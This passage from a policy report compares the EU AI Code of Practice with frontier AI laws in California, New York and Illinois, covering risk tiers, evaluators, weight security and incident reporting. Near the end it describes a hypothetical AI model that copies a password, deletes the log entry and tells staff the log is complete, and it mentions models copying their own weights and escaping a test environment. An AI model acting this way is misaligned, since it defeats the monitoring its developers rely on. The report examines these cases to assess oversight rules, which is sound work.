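A systemic-risk tier is a level of risk that the provider defines in advance by what a model can do. Providers must set tiers for the four fixed risks. These tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the current model has reached.

Take the invented company from the start of the report, whose first model used 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Its framework might define three tiers for cyber offence:

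1. The model helps a beginner find known flaws in software.
2. It breaks into a simulated network of a small firm, without human help, in at least half of its attempts.
3. It completes an attack on a simulated, well-defended network, without human help, in at least 20% of its attempts.

The framework treats the third tier as unacceptable unless the company has strong safeguards in place. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a template for such frameworks. METR's sample tier for cyber offence is also defined by the attacks a model can carry out autonomously. In the template, a tier is "unacceptable" only without adequate safety and security measures. Reaching such a tier therefore leads first to more safeguards, and to a halt if those are not enough.

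Suppose the model succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts at the third-tier test. It seems to be comfortably below the line. But the Code requires a safety margin, which must allow for errors in the assessment, for changes in the source of the risk after the test, and for safeguards that people may get around. With 100 attempts, sampling error alone comes to about 6.4 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.064

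The true rate could be 18.4%. Suppose also that outside testers have raised the company's earlier scores by a quarter because they were better at giving the model tools and instructions. The same correction gives 18.4% × 1.25 = 23%, so the company should treat the model as having reached the third tier.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure. If the company had added five points to its measured score, it would have reached 17% and kept the model in the second tier. The choice of margin can therefore matter as much as the choice of tier, and so can the way a company combines its results. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 19 public benchmarks for the four risks, reworded in ways that kept the harmful content. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted the worst results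 instead of the average. An attacker needs only one wording that works, so the worst case is arguably more relevant for cyber offence, but the Code leaves that choice to the provider.

### When is the risk acceptable?

The Code leaves the provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The provider must describe how it uses its tiers to decide, and justify why that method keeps each risk acceptable. It must also judge the overall risk, since a model just below the acceptable limit on all four risks may be more dangerous than one that is close to the limit on only one. A signatory of the Code sends its reasoning to the AI Office, whereas the provider of a hiring tool, which makes a similar judgement under Article 9, normally keeps its reasoning in its own files.

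Our company now has to show that safeguards make the third tier acceptable. It could block requests that look like attacks and limit the model's full cyber abilities to security professionals whose identity it has checked. It would then hire people to try to defeat both measures. If they get around the block within a day, the company cannot claim that it reduces the risk much.

If the risk is still unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that it will soon become so, the signatory may not continue developing the model, offer it on the market or use it. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. These duties cover continued training and the company's internal use of a model as well as its release.

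The rule is likely to work better for releases than for training. The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. During training, a company may rely on quick tests at the points it chose in its framework, and would look more closely only if those tests, monitoring or an incident raised concerns. If these points are too far apart, the company could train a model past a dangerous tier without noticing.

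### Outside evaluators

Before release, independent outside evaluators must test the model for systemic risk alongside the company's own staff. The Code allows two exceptions.

The first exception is for a model that is similarly safe or safer than a reference model. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, or one that has been through the full process and whose report the AI Office has received. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and must raise no materially different scenario. The provider must also know the reference model well, which it will if it built that model. This exception suits a cheaper version of an existing product, but a company's most capable new model will rarely qualify.

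The second exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It must also treat the lack of an outside test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In our example, that uncertainty would be a reason for a wider margin.

An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the provider financially or operationally and the provider does not control it. The provider still chooses the evaluator but must explain the choice in the model report.

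After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for such research, and it can normally delay their publications by no more than 30 business days. An outside researcher who finds a way around the company's cyber safeguards could therefore publish the method within about six weeks, unless publication would materially increase the risk.

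### Safeguards against misuse and theft

The Code's examples of safety mitigations include cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. The company may choose among them, but its choice must suit how it releases the model. For example, a filter on the company's own servers can't screen what users do with a model once they download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it themselves.

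Until then, the weights need protection, because a thief who copies them gets the model without those filters. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must cover company insiders, an outside group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on the operation, and any other attackers the company expects. The maker of a leading model would have trouble arguing that it does not expect foreign intelligence services, although the text does not name them.

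Companies must encrypt the model's weights, keep a register of every place they are stored, limit who can reach them, and check the backgrounds of staff with access. Insider threats include the model itself, so companies must also isolate models to reduce the risk of a model copying its own weights to another machine. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It is exempt from the security commitment if its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download, because a thief would gain nothing new by stealing it.

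### The model report

The model report brings this evidence together. In it, our company would explain why the cyber risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what conditions would make the argument fail, such as new tools that double the model's success rate. The report must include the results of every relevant evaluation and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the AI Office can examine the model's behaviour directly. It must also include any available reports by the outside evaluators.

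The company decides whether to release a model without needing the AI Office's approval under the Code, and the AI Office checks that decision afterwards. The company must submit its report by the day of release, but an interim version with the main justification is enough at first if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model is similarly safe or safer. If a deliberate change to the model undermines the original justification, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

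The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive material from them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts these summaries among the Code's strengths, whereas CSET criticises the limits on them for reducing public scrutiny. An outside researcher who suspected that our company's margin was too small would probably need more than a high-level summary to prove it.

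### Who inside the company is responsible?

The Code's eighth commitment divides responsibility for risk into four parts. For example, the head of research could own the cyber risk and manage it day to day. A chief risk officer would support and monitor that work, a board committee would oversee it, and the internal auditors would tell the board whether the process was adequate. The Code presumes that a larger company has met this requirement only if different executives are in charge of monitoring risk and building the models. An executive who did both might have to question a release they had promised to customers.

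The people in these roles need staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture, and the Code lists not retaliating against employees who report risks to the authorities as one sign of such a culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on the division of roles, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification. It compares the Code with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers companies a checklist.

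### Who signed, and who refused?

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter covers fewer companies than that, because companies can sign without making a model that poses systemic risk. The AI Office chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code.

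Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had already voiced support for the Code in July 2025, according to CSET.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, as CSET reported, and it was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Article 55 still applies to any of these companies that offer models with systemic risk in the EU.

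### Too lenient, or too strict?

Critics who find the Code too lenient object that companies set their own thresholds. CSET points out that commercial interests could make providers less cautious when they decide how much risk is acceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* adds that the Code requires measurable tiers without giving enough guidance on how to turn them into a working risk management system. METR does not believe that its own template, which draws mainly on the Code, reduces risks to acceptable levels.

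Defenders, including AI Frontiers, reply that a company must commit to its tiers in advance, so it cannot decide what is tolerable when a finished model is waiting for release. This does constrain companies, but only loosely, because they may update their frameworks. A company could in principle raise our example's third tier from 20% to 30% after seeing a disappointing result. It would have to record how and why it made the change and show the AI Office the new version within five business days. How much the tiers constrain a company therefore depends largely on how closely the AI Office reads these changes and whether it objects.

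The opposite objection is that the Code goes beyond the Act. A company might reasonably ask where the Code's outside evaluators, risk officer and register of stored weights came from, since the four duties in Article 55 do not mention them. The European Commission answers that the Code imposes no obligations and only helps providers meet those they already have. This is correct as far as it goes, since a company can refuse to sign and propose another way to control the same risks. But once the Commission suggests a gap analysis against the Code, a company that leaves out one of its measures has to explain the omission. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's commentary, similarly describes the "voluntary" framework as close to a baseline.

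William Fry also saw a risk of two classes of provider, because the Commission promised leniency to signatories still implementing the Code. That leniency was for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, so the complaint is now much weaker. Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, so the public cannot tell whether any company that rejected the Code also had to answer questions about its outside evaluations.

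## What must frontier developers do in California, New York and Illinois?

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but any company that trains a frontier model must follow California's SB 53. The largest developers must follow their own safety frameworks, but they decide how much safety to promise in them.

### Duties of every frontier developer

Some duties apply whatever the developer's revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, but none of these items describes a danger. A developer that already publishes a system card, the technical document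 that usually accompanies a new model, may put the information there.

Release here means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count, and neither does using it inside the company. A developer could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for a year without having to publish a transparency report.

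Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, and may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If our invented company told customers that its new model cannot break into a well-defended network, although the model did so in 12 of 100 attempts in the company's own tests, that statement would probably break the law. If the model had failed every attempt and outside researchers later got it to break in, the company could rely on an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

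These duties have little force for smaller developers because SB 53 provides a civil penalty only for large frontier developers. A company with $300 million in revenue that releases a frontier model without a transparency report breaks the law, but the attorney general would need another statute to fine it. New York's penalty clause is also limited to large frontier developers.

### What the largest developers must publish

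A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. It has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
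- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing the company so that staff carry out these processes;
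- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it.

The EU Code also covers most of these topics and adds instructions for each. SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach to outside evaluators, for example, so a company could write that it rarely consults them.

For these companies, the transparency report must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments of the model, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. Readers can then compare the report with the framework to check whether the company carried out its commitments before releasing the model.

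That check is limited because the company may remove material to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A researcher who suspects that the redactions hide a poor test result cannot obtain the full version, though an attorney general who sues presumably can.

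### Risk inside the company

SB 53 does not require a transparency report for internal use. Instead, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, named after SB 53's official title, links to the portal where companies file these summaries.

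SB 53 requires developers to summarise "any assessment" but sets no minimum number of assessments. Suppose a developer lets a model write and run code on the developer's own servers, assesses the danger in January and does not assess it again until October. The developer owes Cal OES a summary of the January assessment, but arguably nothing further until the October assessment. If its framework promises monthly assessments, however, it has broken the framework.

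These summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but the report need not mention internal-use risk. So the public may never learn what a company told the state about an unreleased model, and any pressure to act on a worrying summary has to come from officials. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to make the company stop using the model.

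### A plan without a minimum

California chose this light form of regulation deliberately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Governor Newsom had convened, set out the principle of "trust but verify" without endorsing any bill. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning as a dilemma: lawmakers who act on too little evidence may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for more may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, likewise describes California as a test bed that preferred disclosure to restrictions on what models can do.

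The result is closer to securities law than to brake regulation. A company that sells shares must disclose its risks truthfully, but it is allowed to be very risky. Similarly, SB 53 requires a frontier developer to define thresholds but does not specify their levels. Our company set its threshold for successful attacks on a well-defended network at 20% of attempts. It would still comply with SB 53 if it set the threshold at 60%, published it and released a model that succeeds in half of its attempts, though Cal OES and the attorney general might be alarmed.

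The legislature acknowledged this in the statute, writing that it intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place. Someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence, and their lawyer could use the developer's framework to show which precautions the developer itself thought necessary.

### When does a promise bind?

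A published framework becomes binding because a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty. For example, after the corporation with $5 billion in revenue buys our invented company, the company's framework might require an outside team to spend at least 20 working days before each release trying to defeat the cyber safeguards, and require the company to repair every serious weakness the team finds.

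Then a competitor launches a product, so the company gives the testers eight days and releases its model with one serious weakness unrepaired. This breaks both parts of the clause, even if no criminal ever exploits the weakness. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation without proving that the model was dangerous. The transparency report makes the breach hard to hide. If the company reports eight days of testing, anyone can compare that with the framework, and if it reports 20, it has also made a false statement.

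A cautious lawyer would have drafted the clause as "We involve outside experts where appropriate", which covers the same topic and which the company could hardly break. The scheme's main weakness is that a company that promises a lot and delivers most of it is in more legal danger than one that promises almost nothing. Publicity partly offsets this, because customers and journalists can see which frameworks are vague. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice.

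The company could also change the promise. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If managers cut the testing period from 20 days to five and released the model a week later, the public could go on reading the old promise for another three weeks. SB 53 does not settle which version binds the company in the meantime. The attorney general could argue that the company must comply with the framework it has published, and the company would answer that the law gives it 30 days to publish. The justification does not have to persuade anyone, so the company could give the competitor's launch as its reason.

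### New York: registration, a fee and power to make rules

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025, and would have barred the release of some dangerous models. But after the fight over SB 1047, state bills were moving from liability towards transparency, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill only on condition that lawmakers amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amended act doesn't bar releases.

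The framework and transparency-report duties in New York and California are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but one difference could matter. The amended New York text, published by the State Senate, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York officials could therefore object that the phrase "where appropriate" is not a detailed description. New York also keeps more control over internal-use summaries, because a developer needs the agreement of the new office within DFS, the state's financial regulator, to use a schedule other than every three months.

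The largest addition is a form of registration. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the DFS office and pay its share of the office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the developer's names and addresses and three contacts for official inquiries. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of that company or has done so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any important detail changes.

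A developer does not have to show that its model is safe to file the statement, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. The statement covers the company and its owners, and the act gives the office no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. Officials can use it to find out whom to call during an emergency and who profits from the company. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. A developer that fails to file, or files false information, risks a penalty of 1,000 dollars a day on top of any unpaid fee.

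The fee pays for supervision, so the office does not depend entirely on the state budget. DFS divides its costs among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares", but the act does not specify in proportion to what. If the office costs eight million dollars a year and eight companies are covered, equal shares would come to one million dollars each. Shares based on revenue would look very different. If the eight companies together earn 400 billion dollars, the corporation that owns our company, with five billion, would pay:

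8 million × 5 / 400 = 100,000 dollars

DFS can settle such questions by making rules, and California gave Cal OES no comparable power. The office may also consider requiring further reports or publications, and the act mentions information after a critical safety incident and frameworks sent directly to the office. New York can therefore ask for more evidence without new legislation. This power probably would not let DFS set a maximum level of risk, because the additions the act describes all concern reporting and publication.

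It is unclear how far DFS has got with its rules or the disclosure form. The duty to file, the fee and the rulemaking power all take effect on 1 January 2027, and the act sets no earlier date for registration and no grace period. A large developer with a model already running in New York needs to know by that day what to file and how much to pay.

The office may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's sharing clause covers only incident reports and reports from employees. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel between states. A state that notices a worrying pattern in one company's summaries could then ask whether other states have seen it too.

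### Illinois: the same duties in two stages

Illinois modelled SB 315, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on the laws of New York and California, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026), published while the bill awaited the governor's signature, reported that the bill borrowed the requirement for developers to write protocols against catastrophes.

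The framework is due a year after the act's other documents, but the delay changes little for a company that has had to publish one in California since 2026. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the independent audits that start with it are annual. An auditor could count how many days our company's outside testers actually had, but would find little to measure when checking compliance with the clause about experts "where appropriate", so the audits make the framework's wording matter even more.

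Other states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks, despite federal opposition. KPMG suggests that the state requirements could become a national standard in practice. A large developer has good reason to write one framework for all the states. If it does, the framework it publishes in California would also reflect the detail that New York requires.

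### Is disclosure enough?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which John Bailey wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Mandated transparency also holds developers to their own safety commitments. Before SB 53, a company could drop a voluntary promise without explanation. Now it must publish the change and its reasons, and it can face a lawsuit if it ignores the promise.

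The argument about speed is convincing against rules that fix a particular test or score, because a benchmark that separates safe from dangerous models this year may be useless next year. It is less convincing against a general duty to keep risk acceptable, such as the one in the EU Code, which still lets companies choose their own tests and tiers.

Critics object that truthful disclosure does not stop a dangerous release. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to ensure that laboratories make decisions in the public interest. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote in June 2026 that it was "time to go beyond transparency". Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports that he wants mandatory testing and a federal power to block or reverse the release of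 models that fail, as with aircraft. Large companies can bear the cost of mandatory tests more easily than new competitors can, so the effect of such a proposal on smaller firms needs careful examination, but this concern does not answer the objection about dangerous releases.

California's government has moved towards the critics' position. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom presented recommendations for the state, instead of each company, to set baseline safety standards. Developers would need independent testing during training and deployment, and a verified way to shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. SB 53 contains none of these powers, and the proposals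 would turn California's disclosure law into something much closer to a design law.

The recommendations also fit the original argument for SB 53 better than they may seem to. If disclosure was meant to gather evidence for later rules, then the scheme was designed to allow stricter rules after a year of serious incidents. It is harder to tell whether the state learned enough from the companies' filings to set a sensible baseline, or is reacting mainly to incidents that became public anyway.

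### The state laws beside the EU Code

The EU Code and the state laws share many terms, including frameworks, thresholds and outside evaluators. But the Code requires a company to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, while the state laws require it to show that it did what it said it would do.

Suppose our company's successor model, the one above the states' compute threshold, also scores 12% on the network test. Under the Code, the safety margin raises that to 23%, above the company's limit of 20%, so the company would need strong safeguards before release. California requires no margin. If the company's framework applies the limit to the measured score, 12% is low enough and the company may release the model. If the company commits in its framework to the same margin as in the EU but leaves it out, the release violates SB 53.

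The table compares the design duties of the largest developers, leaving out incident reports and New York's registration.

| Duty | EU Code, for signatories | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public; describes the developer's approach | Public; describes in detail how the developer handles each topic | Required from January 2028 |
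| Risks covered | Four fixed risks and any others the provider identifies | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Evidence at release | Full model report to the AI Office | Public transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | As in California | Transparency report from January 2027 |
| Outside evaluators | Required before release, with two exceptions | Developer describes its approach and how far evaluators took part | As in California | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
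| Standard the developer must meet | Remaining risk is acceptable | Developer follows its own framework | Developer follows its own framework | Developer follows its own framework, from 2028 |

The states' standard is easier to enforce because a court can decide from emails and calendars whether testers had eight days or 20. Deciding whether a 23% success rate is acceptable requires technical judgement, so the AI Office needs staff who can argue the point with the model's developers.

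A company that operates in both the EU and California may unintentionally combine the two standards if it publishes its EU framework as its Californian one. California's attorney general can then enforce every risk tier and safety margin in it. This would protect the public more than either law does alone, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to write a separate, vaguer framework for California.

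## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Safeguards sometimes fail after release, and incident rules determine whether the company must tell anyone outside it. The European Commission's draft guidance lists early warning for authorities, accountability for providers and quick correction among the purposes of reporting, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, that had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since added their own in their frontier AI laws.

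The EU calls a reportable event a "serious incident", and the three states call it a "critical safety incident". Many events meet only one of these definitions.

### Serious incidents in EU law

The definition is in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. There must be an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, and it must cause, directly or indirectly, at least one of these harms:

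- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a disruption to how critical infrastructure is run, if it is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- serious damage to property or the environment.

The opening words are broad. Examples in the draft guidance include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to the law firm Hunton. But an incident must be reported only if the harm has happened. If the provider of our ranking tool catches a faulty update before any employer uses it, the provider does not have to report the near miss, however bad the results would have been.

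"Indirectly" covers cases where a person acts on the system's output. If a recruiter rejects an applicant because the tool wrongly gave her a low score, the tool has still indirectly led to the rejection. Causation is harder to establish when several systems interact. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance for assuming that each incident involves one system and one occurrence. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose, although nobody had agreed to raise them. In such a case, each provider could truthfully say that its own system had worked normally.

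Some of the listed harms are much easier to establish than others. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a power cut that engineers repair the same day may not count. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), whether property damage counts under the draft guidance depends on how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. For environmental harm, the guidance refers to existing EU directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

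The item on fundamental rights has no such qualifier. Read literally, it would require a provider to report that its tool had ranked one woman lower because of her sex, but not that a patient had suffered a minor injury. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many terms in the definition as vague. A threshold for rights infringements would be especially useful, because a provider that reports every suspected case of bias could overwhelm the authority with reports, and one that waits until it is certain will usually report late.

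### High-risk systems: Article 73

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks products already on sale) in the country where it happened. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It ordinarily has at most 15 days, but only ten if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was seriously and irreversibly disrupted. If it doesn't have all the facts by then, it may file an incomplete report and add the rest later.

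The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms people's collective interests across several member states. If an update makes the ranking tool mark down women at hospitals in France, Poland and Spain at the same time, the provider may have two days to report, rather than the 15 it would have if the fault affected only one country.

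After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The safer course under Article 73 is to switch off or restrict the system, save the version that caused the harm and its logs, notify the authority, and then install any patch. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted, and inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights.

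Some providers report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Under the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they do so if the same company or corporate group developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The same applies to high-risk systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists this among the Omnibus's steps towards central enforcement. If our invented company builds a hiring tool on its own model, for example, it reports to the AI Office, whereas a small vendor that licenses the same model for the same purpose reports to a national authority. The Omnibus leaves several fields with national authorities, including critical infrastructure and AI inside regulated products.

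For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. Device makers already report deaths and injuries under the EU's medical-device rules, so this limit avoids duplicate reporting. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

### When does Article 73 start?

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 73 would apply, and the Omnibus did not amend that article. It postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a later chapter, so the reporting duty has formally applied since August. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 does not cover any systems.

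The Omnibus's transitional clause supports this reading. If a high-risk system is already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act as a whole, and not just its design rules, applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Reporting therefore most plausibly begins in practice on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus doesn't state this outright, so an authority could disagree, and a provider whose system causes a death in 2027 would be unwise to rely on the argument.

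Under the clause, a hiring tool for private employers that is already on sale by then is exempt from the reporting duty as well as the design rules, however many applicants it harms, until its provider significantly changes the design.

The guidance is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's website notice *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's website still offered the draft, and no final version appears to have followed by early December, so providers should treat the draft's examples as provisional. Spain's AI supervisor has published its own guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To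 Support Compliance* describes as a procedural framework.

### General-purpose models: Article 55 and the Code

Since August 2025, Article 55 has required makers of the most capable models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days, but the Code's ninth commitment does, as explained in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal.

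| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
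| Follow-up | Complete report, no fixed date | Update every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final report | No separate deadline | Within 60 days of resolution |

The five-day category goes further than the Act's definition. Stealing a model's weights does not in itself kill anyone or disrupt a power grid, so it is hard to fit into Article 3(49) unless the developer's loss counts as serious harm to property. Signatories to the Code must report the theft anyway. A company that rejected the Code could argue that Article 55 does not require a report until the theft causes one of the listed harms. The AI Office would probably reply that a company cannot meet its duty under Article 55 to keep a model secure without reporting the model's theft, but that reply relies on the security duty, not on the wording of the reporting duty.

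Companies that sign the Code must prepare for incidents by setting up processes and assigning staff to track relevant information throughout a model's life, because evidence is often scattered across systems and easily overwritten by the time anyone notices harm. For example, if a company deletes its records of customers' conversations after 30 days, and a hospital reports a harmful answer 40 days after a conversation, the company can no longer find out what the model wrote or which filter failed. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

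### Critical safety incidents in the states

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. SB 53 lists four categories:

1. **Compromised weights:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
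2. **Catastrophe:** harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour during an evaluation designed to provoke such deception does not count.

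The first three categories all require actual harm, but the amount varies widely. Compromised weights or loss of control must be reported if even one person is injured. A catastrophe requires mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, which the state would probably learn of without a report. New York's second category may also be slightly smaller than California's, despite the same wording, because New York defines catastrophic risk more narrowly.

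The injury requirement works poorly for stolen weights because a developer can see from its own records that somebody copied a model, but usually cannot see what the thief does with the copy. If criminals used stolen weights to attack a chemical plant eight months later and a worker was burned, the developer would have to report it only if someone traced the attack back to its model.

SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The phrase clearly covers a model that copies itself to another machine and keeps running after its developer tries to stop it. It is less clear whether it covers a model that malfunctions while following instructions, or one that a criminal directs after tricking it into ignoring its owner.

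Deception is the only category that allows for a report before anyone is hurt, and all of its conditions must be met. Suppose our company uses its successor model to maintain its servers. The model copies a password it isn't supposed to have, deletes the log entry recording this, and tells staff that the log is complete. It has deceived its developer and defeated the developer's monitoring during ordinary work. The company must still decide whether the behaviour demonstrates a materially greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and it could plausibly conclude that one hidden password does not. If the model had used the password openly and left the log alone, there would be no deception, and the company would not have to report even a clear breach of its rules. Arnold and Llerena doubt that every condition was met in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment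 and attacked another company.

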